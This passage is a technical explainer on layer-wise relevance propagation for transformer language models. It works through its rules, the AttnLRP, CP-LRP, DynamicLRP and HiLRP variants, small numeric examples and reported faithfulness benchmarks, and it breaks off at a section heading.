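# Layer-wise relevance propagation in large language models, from token attributions to semantic dependency graphs

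## What layer-wise relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a neural network's output score among the network's inputs. It starts with one output number, such as the score a language model computes for "Paris" as the next word of a sentence, and passes it backward one layer at a time, splitting it at every step until each input has a share. This share is the input's relevance, and it can be negative. Researchers devised LRP for image classifiers in 2015 and later adapted it to transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. The calculation needs a model's weights and internal activations, so work on LRP in language models mostly uses models whose weights anyone can download.

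People compute relevances to find out which parts of a prompt a model used to produce a given word. It is hard to tell whether relevances identify those parts, even in a network with two inputs.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

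$$\text{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A sampling procedure picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A hundred-token answer therefore takes a hundred predictions, and an attribution normally concerns just one of them.

Inside the model, each token starts as an embedding, a vector that often has thousands of coordinates. Every layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes out the usual arrangement for a model that generates text from left to right, in which layer $l$ computes

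$$X_{\text{mid}} = X^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(X^{(l-1)}))$$
$$X^{(l)} = X_{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(X_{\text{mid}}))$$

Each block adds its output to the vector it received. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model multiplies the final hidden state by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token, to get the logits, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes.

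Attention is the only block that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from every hidden state by linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $j$ with the key at position $i$ measures how strongly $j$ should draw on $i$. Softmax turns those products into attention weights that sum to one, and the head's output at $j$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights. In matrix form, with $d_k$ the length of a key vector,

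$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a non-linear activation function to each number, then another linear map. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, but many language models use smoother functions such as SiLU. Normalization rescales a vector before each block. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries.

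### Attributions, and four ways to get one without LRP

An attribution divides the credit for one prediction among the inputs by giving each input a signed score. For a language model, the prediction is usually the logit of a chosen token. Many methods compute a score for each coordinate of each embedding, then sum these scores to get one per input token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey dozens of methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent. Two methods with different assumptions can give different scores for the same prediction without either containing an error.

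The most direct method is leave-one-out. Remove one input, run the model again and record the change:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $f$ is the output score and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. A positive score means that removing part $i$ lowered $f$. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) uses leave-one-out as its reference because it depends only on the model's outputs, not on how the model is built. Its drawback is that it needs a separate forward pass for each part, or 2,000 extra passes for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. It also requires choosing how to remove a part. Deleting a token shifts all the later ones, while setting its embedding to zero gives the model an input unlike any in its training.

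Gradient times input takes much less computation. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and one backward pass yields all the slopes. But a slope only describes how the output changes close to the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but it is flat at $x = 2$, so the method gives the input a score of zero there.

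Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big)\, dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to input $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the flat example, the average slope is ½ and the input is 2, which gives the full credit of 1. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, and the scores depend on the baseline.

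Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), uses only attention weights to estimate how much of each input token reaches each later position. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, with an added term for the residual connections, and leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward blocks. It also gives the same scores for every candidate next token, so it can't separate the reasons for "Paris" from the reasons for "London".

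### The rules of LRP

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They wanted to identify which pixels in an image were evidence for a class such as "cat" and which were evidence against it. Two years later, *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the method to text classifiers, assigning each input a positive or negative relevance.

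The defining condition is conservation. If $R^{(l)}_i$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, the relevances in every layer must sum to the output score:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R^{(l+1)}_j = \sum_i R^{(l)}_i = \dots = \sum_i R^{(1)}_i$$

Conservation makes each relevance a share of the output. A relevance of 2 out of a logit of 10 is a fifth of the total, although the positive relevances may sum to more than 100 percent if others are negative. Conservation otherwise constrains the scores very little. Bach and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose output is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The relevances sum to the output, but every input receives the same sign as the output, including inputs that lowered it. The group therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, and then proposed particular rules.

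For a linear layer the rule is proportional sharing. Let $x_i$ be an input to neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ the weight between them and $b_j$ the bias, a constant that the layer adds regardless of its input. The input's contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and the neuron's total before activation is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. Each input then receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

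Under the epsilon rule, an input that supplied two thirds of a neuron's total receives two thirds of the neuron's relevance. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the total, its relevance has the opposite sign to the neuron's.

The small positive number $\varepsilon$ guards against division by a total close to zero. Suppose that two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a neuron with a relevance of 1. The total is 0.01, so without $\varepsilon$ the inputs would receive 500 and −499. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ they receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These shares are much smaller, but they sum to only 0.09, because $\varepsilon$ has absorbed the other 91 percent of the relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a value of 0.1 on a small network and reports a smoother spread of relevance, because the larger $\varepsilon$ damps the neurons with small totals. As $\varepsilon$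 grows very large, the relevance passed to the inputs approaches zero.

Biases absorb relevance too. If a neuron has input contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1, its total is 4. If its relevance is also 4, the inputs receive 2 and 1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. In general, with $\varepsilon$ at zero, the inputs together receive $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. One can treat the bias as an extra input with a constant value of one, so that the total including its share is still conserved, or spread its share over the real inputs. Either way, the relevances of a prompt's tokens need not sum to the logit. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a recent restatement of the method, describes relevance as conserved only "up to the share absorbed by biases and stabilizers".

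An activation function such as ReLU has one number going in and one coming out, so there is nothing to divide. All the relevance passes through unchanged:

$$R^{(l-1)}_i = R^{(l)}_i$$

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which extends LRP to attention, calls this the identity rule. The epsilon rule also covers residual additions, since a sum is a linear layer whose weights are all one. Attention and normalization need further rules because they multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input.

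In a ReLU network without biases, these two rules reduce LRP to gradient times input when $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The relevance of each neuron can be written as its activation times some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. An active neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the epsilon rule becomes $R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij} c_j$, where the sum runs over active neurons. The factors $c$ therefore follow the chain rule, as gradients do. Sarpong and Commey list this among the known equivalences between methods. The equivalence does not hold for smoother activation functions, because the identity rule in effect replaces the slope of the function with the ratio of its output to its input. For SiLU at an input of −2, the ratio is about 0.12 and the slope about −0.09, so the two methods can disagree even on the sign of a contribution.

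LRP is attractive mainly because it requires less computation than leave-one-out. Achtibat and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for a memory-saving version, regardless of how many tokens the prompt contains. The backward pass also gives a relevance score for every hidden neuron.

### A network where relevance and removal disagree

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

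$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + h_2$$

At the input $x = (2, 1)$ the first neuron computes ReLU(3) = 3 and the second computes ReLU(−1) = 0, so the output is 3.

LRP starts with a relevance of 3 at the output. The epsilon rule, with $\varepsilon$ negligibly small, divides it in proportion to the contributions of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are 3 and 0, so $h_1$ receives all of it. The identity rule passes this relevance back unchanged through the ReLU. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to the total of 3 inside $h_1$, so they receive relevances of 2 and 1, which sum to 3 as conservation requires.

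Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the first neuron to 2 and activates the second, which now computes ReLU(2) = 2, so the output rises to 4. Leave-one-out therefore gives $x_2$ a score of 3 − 4 = −1, whereas LRP gave it +1. Setting $x_1$ to zero instead lowers the output to 1, so its leave-one-out score is 3 − 1 = 2, the same as its LRP relevance.

The same exercise applies to the other methods and to the Shapley value, an attribution from game theory that averages the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added.

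| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Four of the five rows have the correct total but differ on whether $x_2$ mattered at all, so a correct total is no evidence that the split is right. Leave-one-out does not conserve the total, because the effects of removing inputs one at a time need not add up to the effect of removing them together.

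The disagreement over $x_2$ comes from the inactive neuron, $h_2$. At its original value of 1, $x_2$ adds 1 to $h_1$ and holds $h_2$ at zero. LRP can record only the first effect, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the output and so receives no relevance to pass on. Lowering $x_2$ from 1 to ⅔ reduces the output, as its positive relevance suggests. Below ⅔, $h_2$ switches on and the output starts to climb.

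The relevances are defensible as an account of how the actual score of 3 came about, but they have the wrong sign as a prediction of what would happen without $x_2$. You et al. point out that LRP equals leave-one-out exactly in a purely linear network. Non-linear steps break this equality, and You et al. measured a gap between LRP and leave-one-out in real transformers.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and perturbation curves

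In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. People tend to judge a prompt's highlighted words by whether the highlighting makes sense to them. This tests plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg argue is the wrong test for most purposes. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful one possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

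Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

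Human-made answer keys have the same weakness. Achtibat and colleagues use one for SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They measure how often the most relevant token lies inside the passage that contains the answer, and they correctly call this plausibility. They acknowledge that the measure assumes the model relies on that passage alone, which is not entirely accurate.

Tests of faithfulness usually work by erasure: if an attribution ranks some tokens as important, deleting them should change the output. A perturbation curve makes this systematic. Rank the tokens by relevance, replace them one after another with a neutral baseline, and plot the model's logit after each replacement. Achtibat and colleagues use an embedding of zeros as the baseline. When the most relevant tokens go first, the curve of a faithful attribution should drop quickly. When the least relevant go first,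 it should stay high for as long as possible. The usual summary is the area between the two curves,

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{least relevant first}} - A_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

where each $A$ is the average logit over the steps of its curve. A larger value means a more faithful attribution, and random rankings average out at zero. Some researchers run the procedure in the other direction, starting from an empty input and inserting tokens in order of relevance. The result is a matter of degree, which suits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that no explanation is perfectly faithful and that the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model and task.

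Erasing part of an input may lower the score simply because the network wasn't trained on inputs like the altered one. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this flaw about images with altered pixels, and a prompt full of zeroed embeddings is at least as unlike the training data. Comparing two curves helps, since both contain damaged inputs, but it doesn't remove the problem. Erasure tests also tend to assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing.

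The two-input network violates that assumption. LRP ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$. Removing the most relevant input first takes the output from 3 to 1 to 0, an average of 4/3. Removing the least relevant first takes it from 3 to 4 to 0, an average of 7/3, so $\Delta A$ is 1 for LRP. Leave-one-out gives the inputs scores of 2 and −1, which produce the same ranking and the same $\Delta A$. The curves depend only on the ranking, so they don't reflect that the two methods give $x_2$ opposite signs.

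## AttnLRP: sending relevance through attention

The epsilon and identity rules do not cover three of a transformer's operations: softmax, normalization, and products of two activations, such as attention weights multiplied by value vectors. The versions of LRP now used on language models differ mainly in how they handle these operations. Most importantly, they differ in whether a token can get credit for directing the model's attention or only for the information that attention carries forward.

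### Where the basic rules fail

The epsilon rule requires one factor of a product to be a fixed weight. In a single product $o = av$ with relevance $R$, whichever factor is not the fixed weight is the only input and receives all of $R$. In a transformer, both factors depend on the prompt, so both should receive a share, but applying the rule to each in turn assigns a total of $2R$. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the same doubling occurs in the matrix product of attention weights and values.

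Normalization has the opposite problem. If RMSNorm receives the vector (3, 4), whose root mean square is about 3.54, its first output is 3/3.54, or 0.85. To explain this output, one might linearize the function, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation at the current input, and credit each input with its value times its slope. The 3 then gets a relevance of 0.54 and the 4 gets −0.54. These must sum to zero because scaling the whole vector up or down leaves the output unchanged, so the output has no slope in that direction. The entire 0.85 is assigned to the constant term of the approximation, which acts as a bias.

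Real normalization layers add a small constant $\delta$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a little relevance does get through. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much for LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\delta + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

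With a variance of 1 and a typical $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$, one millionth of the relevance remains. Achtibat and colleagues say the bias absorbs 99 percent, but by their own figures it absorbs 99.9999 percent.

Softmax poses another problem because part of its output doesn't come from its inputs, the attention scores (scaled dot products of queries and keys). When all $N$ scores are zero, softmax still returns weights of $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues criticize three earlier adaptations of LRP to attention, from 2017 to 2021, for how they handle this constant part. Two applied the identity rule despite it, and the third spread it evenly over the inputs. Either way, a score of zero can receive relevance, and the next step backward then has to divide by that zero. On a LLaMA 2-7B prompt about Mount Everest, these rules produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while more stable rules kept them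 between −4 and 4.

### CP-LRP: freezing the attention weights

Ali and colleagues avoided all three problems by treating some activations, namely the attention weights and the denominators of the normalization layers, as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass is unchanged.

A normalization layer with a frozen denominator is linear. For the vector (3, 4), the first output becomes 3 times a constant, so the 3 gets all of the 0.85 and the 4 gets nothing. Attention becomes linear too, because a head's output is now a sum of value vectors with fixed weights, and the epsilon rule applies:

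$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Here $i$ is the position that the head reads from, $j$ the position it writes to, and $p$ one coordinate of the vector. The formula omits the small stabilizer in the denominator. This variant is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Ali and colleagues showed that plain gradient times input gains or loses relevance inside an attention head, by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the head averages. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the model computes the attention scores from those same vectors.

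Their experiments used classifiers of movie reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. They started with an empty input, added the parts of the original input in order of relevance, and measured the average probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised the score to 0.855, freezing only the denominators raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. On IMDB, a larger set of reviews, freezing only the attention weights made the score slightly worse. Freezing the denominators helped more than freezing the attention weights on all nine datasets, so these results are much better evidence for the normalization rule than for the attention rule.

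Freezing the attention weights also has a drawback: queries and keys receive no relevance. Take the prompt "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in London. Anna lives in", and suppose that one head copies "Paris" to the final position. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the value vector at "Paris". But the head attended to "Paris" rather than "London" because of a match between a query and a key, and no relevance passing through this head is traced back through that match. As a result, the second "Anna" may receive little relevance even if it determined the answer.

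### Deriving the AttnLRP rules

Achtibat and colleagues let relevance into the attention weights. They start from the same linearization that causes trouble in normalization layers. At the current input, each output $f_j$ of a layer equals a sum of slopes times inputs plus a constant:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$. If every term takes its proportional share of the output's relevance, the inputs receive

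$$R_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}$$

and the constant $\tilde{b}_j$ absorbs the rest. For a linear layer this is the epsilon rule without its stabilizer. For anything else, someone has to decide where to measure the slopes and whether the constant may keep its share. Achtibat and colleagues decide this separately for each operation. Their main guide is whether the operation returns zero when its inputs are zero.

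A linear approximation of the product $av$ has a constant term. The slopes with respect to $a$ and $v$ are $v$ and $a$, so each factor contributes $av$. These contributions sum to $2av$, so the constant is $-av$. Since zero input gives zero output, Achtibat and colleagues leave no relevance with the constant. They either divide it equally between the factors or drop it and rescale the contributions. Either way, each factor gets half the relevance. The Shapley value with a baseline of zero gives the same answer, because the product stays at zero until the second factor is added, and each factor is added second in half of the possible orders.

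In an attention head, the epsilon rule first divides an output among the terms of its sum. The equal split then divides each term between its attention weight and its value. The attention weight receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and the value receives the same expression summed over $j$ instead of $p$. The factor of 2 removes the doubling.

Softmax does not return zero for zero inputs, so here the constant keeps its share. Write $x_i$ for the attention scores, $s_i$ for the resulting weights and $R'_i$ for the relevance that the weights received. The slope of $s_j$ with respect to $x_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ when $i$ and $j$ are the same and $-s_i s_j$ otherwise. Putting these slopes into the general formula and adding up over the outputs gives

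$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares the relevance a weight received with the share it would have received if the total had been divided in proportion to the weights. For a positive attention score, the result is positive when the weight received more than that share. An attention score of zero always gets zero relevance, so the next step backward has no relevance to amplify.

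For normalization, AttnLRP keeps Ali and colleagues' solution and adds a derivation. Linearizing around zero instead of the current input makes each output depend only on the corresponding input. The identity rule then follows if the constant term receives no relevance.

Each attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, so the product rule splits its relevance equally between them. The epsilon rule then propagates the query's half to the hidden state at the attending position, and the key's half to the hidden state at the position it attends to. Positional encodings also affect these dot products and raise a separate problem.

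### The rules on one head

In a simple example, an attention head reads from two positions whose value vectors have one coordinate each. The attention scores are 1.386 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The values are 1 and 3, so the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. We assume the output's relevance is also 1.4.

CP-LRP divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms of the sum, so the values get 0.8 and 0.6. AttnLRP leaves half of that, 0.4 and 0.3, with the values and sends the other 0.7 to the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first attention score

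$$1.386 \times (0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.7) \approx -0.22$$

and gives the second one nothing, because it is zero. The constant in softmax absorbs the remaining 0.92.

Adding 1 to both attention scores changes their relevances, even though the weights and the output stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, attention scores (1.386, 0) | AttnLRP, attention scores (2.386, 1) |
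|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second value | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| First attention score | 0 | −0.22 | −0.38 |
| Second attention score | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Constant in softmax | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The −0.22 reflects an effect that CP-LRP misses. The first position has the smaller value, so its high attention score lowered the output. If both attention scores were zero, the weights would be equal and the output would be 2 instead of 1.4. AttnLRP gets the direction of this effect right, and it can pass relevance back to whatever produced the query and the keys. In the prompt about Anna and Ben, that could include the second "Anna".

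The last column is harder to defend. The two sets of attention scores produce the same head output, yet one gives the second position no relevance through its key and the other gives it some. The total is the same in both cases, so the shift only moves relevance between positions. This does no harm if the extra 1 comes from a bias in the layer that computes the keys, because that bias absorbs the difference one step later. But the difference stays with the tokens if the extra 1 comes from a component that the hidden states at both positions share.

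Relevance is also not conserved. Of the 1.4 that entered the head, only 0.48 continues toward the input. When a head puts all its weight on one position, the bracket in the softmax rule is zero everywhere, and exactly half of the relevance disappears. Counting the constant as an extra input, like a bias, restores the total, but the relevances of a prompt's tokens are then no longer shares of the logit in any useful sense. Sending relevance through attention also doesn't always bring the relevances closer to the effects of removing tokens, since You et al. found that CP-LRP can agree better with leave-one-out.

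### The 2024 tests

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on models that were current in early 2024. They used LLaMA 2-7B to classify IMDB reviews, after training a new final layer for that task, and to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles from 512 tokens of context. For each task, they measured the area between the two perturbation curves on 4,000 samples. They also ran the SQuAD v2 plausibility test, which checks the top-ranked token, on Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL.

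| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

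AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, though on Flan-T5 it ties with a version of attention rollout that weights each attention matrix by its gradient. That version also beats CP-LRP on three of the four tests. A second SQuAD measure is the overlap between all the positively scored tokens and the answer passage. On Mixtral, AttnLRP scored 0.72 on this measure, below the 0.83 scored by AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect.

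The jump from 0.50 to 0.96 on Mixtral invites the conclusion that sending relevance through attention nearly doubles the accuracy. A second experiment shows otherwise. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP everywhere and switched to the AttnLRP rules one component at a time:

| Rules in use | LLaMA 2-7B, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
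| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP also in gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| AttnLRP also in expert routing | – | – | 0.96 |

The feed-forward blocks of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral contain a gate: they compute two linear maps of the hidden state, apply SiLU to one and multiply the results, which creates another product of two activations. Mixtral also has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, at each layer. It selects a few for each token and weights their outputs with a softmax. AttnLRP applies its product and softmax rules here too, and these applications account for roughly half of the improvement, although the exact share might change if the components were switched in a different order.

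Achtibat and colleagues also partly built the CP-LRP baseline themselves. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gates or expert routing, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the 2022 method by freezing the gate and the routing weights. In models with neither, AttnLRP's gain over CP-LRP is small, such as from 0.91 to 0.94 on Flan-T5. On an image classifier, where both methods used a less noisy rule for linear layers, the area between the curves rose only from 6.06 to 6.19. For such models, Achtibat and colleagues suggest freezing the attention weights if speed matters.

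Achtibat and colleagues also tested the relevances of hidden neurons. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. They switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets. The model then placed the bears among the "sugary treats of the candy store". This intervention is better evidence than a sensible-looking heatmap, since it changes what the model does. But they tried it on only a few chosen prompts, and without a comparison to CP-LRP it can't show that finding these neurons required the new attention rules.

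Memory limits the use of LRP on large models. Even with the memory-saving version, Achtibat and colleagues could not run LRP on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with its full context of 4,096 tokens on a machine with four 40-gigabyte GPUs. Perturbation methods did fit because they store much less, although they need many more passes.

### Computing relevance with an ordinary gradient

The first AttnLRP software, a toolkit called LXT, replaced the backward computation of every layer with its own code. A simpler method relies on PyTorch and similar libraries, which record each operation of the forward pass and then apply the chain rule to obtain gradients. These libraries also let a programmer detach a value, which leaves the value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. Ali and colleagues implemented CP-LRP in a few lines by detaching the attention weights and the normalization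 denominators, then computing gradient times input.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, extended the trick to AttnLRP. The equal split for products was the missing piece. They rewrite a product as two halves and detach one:

$$\hat{o} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,av + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,av\right]_{\text{detached}}$$

The output $\hat{o}$ still equals $av$, so the model's output doesn't change. But only the first half has a gradient, so gradient times input gives each factor half the relevance. In the two-position head, the gradient with respect to the first value is now 0.4 instead of 0.8, and multiplying it by the value, 1, gives 0.4, which matches the rule.

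Softmax needs no modification. If the relevance of each attention weight is the weight times its gradient, the chain rule produces exactly the softmax rule. AttnLRP is therefore gradient times input at this step, which is why it doesn't conserve relevance there. Activation functions need a change because the identity rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Writing $g(z)$ as $z$ times the detached ratio $g(z)/z$ makes the gradient equal that ratio.

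Arras and colleagues timed their version against LXT on 1,000 sentences and two types of GPU. Theirs ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. They also found that early implementations of LRP for transformers, including the one from 2022, had applied the rules only inside attention blocks and used ordinary gradients for the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. They date the first implementation for a complete transformer to 2023. Results labeled "LRP" from those years may therefore come from different calculations.

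### DynamicLRP: rules for every operation

Detaching still requires someone to find every product, activation function and normalization layer in each model's code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) automates this with a system called DynamicLRP, released in December 2025. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax. It follows the graph of operations that PyTorch already records for computing gradients, and applies the matching rule at each node.

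PyTorch saves only the values it needs to compute gradients, and LRP sometimes needs others. Dividing relevance between $a$ and $b$ in the sum $a + b$ requires both numbers, but PyTorch doesn't save them because the gradient of a sum is 1 whatever they are. When DynamicLRP reaches such a node, it creates a placeholder called a promise and continues toward the input until it finds an operation whose result PyTorch did save. It then repeats the forward operations in between to recover the missing numbers, computes the split, and passes the relevance to the point it has reached.

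Residual connections can leave two branches of a promise waiting for each other. DynamicLRP lets a waiting branch look ahead for the value it needs before passing any relevance. Lee and colleagues prove that the running time still grows no faster than that of an ordinary backward pass, although the promises take extra memory.

Across 15 models for text, images and audio, the rules covered all but one of 31,465 nodes. The exception was a weight-normalization operation in a speech model. The rules also bring LRP to models such as RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which the AttnLRP software in the comparison didn't support.

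The faithfulness results are mixed. DynamicLRP did worse than AttnLRP on Llama-3.2-1B, where the area between perturbation curves was 3.18 against 3.73 on IMDB and 2.59 against 3.16 on Wikipedia. The two tied on an image classifier. DynamicLRP did better on question answering with BERT, where its top token fell in the correct answer 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for AttnLRP. Lee and colleagues attribute the Llama results to DynamicLRP spreading relevance over more tokens, which they say lowers its scores on ranking-based measures. They consider the underlying signal equally good, but support this mainly with a visual comparison.

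The rule for addition may be part of the explanation. DynamicLRP divides relevance in proportion to absolute size, so $a$ receives $|a|/(|a|+|b|)$ of the total. Suppose a residual addition combines 5 and −3 and has a relevance of 2. The epsilon rule gives them 5 and −3, while DynamicLRP gives them 1.25 and 0.75. With DynamicLRP, neither share can be larger in size than the total, but the −3 gets positive credit even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues' example of a linear classifier had the same weakness. A transformer has two residual additions in every layer, so the choice of rule could matter a lot, but Lee and colleagues do not test it separately.

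### HiLRP: when conservation fails unnoticed

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to vision transformers that reduce an image's resolution in stages and contain operations AttnLRP has no rules for. On four of five such models, the relevance at the input summed to zero. On the fifth, it summed to about three times the logit. These errors weren't visible in the heatmaps. A set of scores has a largest one even when it sums to zero, and the most relevant pixel still fell on the labeled object in 80 to 98 percent of the images.

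The zeros come from normalization. If even one normalization layer runs without its special rule, it uses the ordinary gradient and the relevance collapses, with no error message. This can easily happen, since a software library may define its own variant of LayerNorm that a programmer's modification misses. HiLRP therefore checks every normalization layer and stops if one runs without its rule.

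HiLRP's other main repair is a return to CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, this kept 0.82 of the relevance, whereas AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29. They also report that on a standard vision transformer the softmax rule located objects better, although its conservation error was more than twice as large. HiLRP still does not fully conserve relevance. The relevance that reached the pixels summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the logit, which they trace mostly to a rule for linear and convolutional layers that favors positive contributions.

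Comparing the sum of the relevances with the logit takes almost no computation, and it would catch a missed normalization layer in a language model just as well. The check is less informative for AttnLRP, whose sums fall short of the logit even when every rule is in place. But conservation is a weak reason to prefer CP-LRP, as the two-input network showed. On LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP's attention rules improved the perturbation scores on both tasks despite losing relevance, and Nishankar and colleagues did not test any models that generate text.

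## Relevance assigned to token positions

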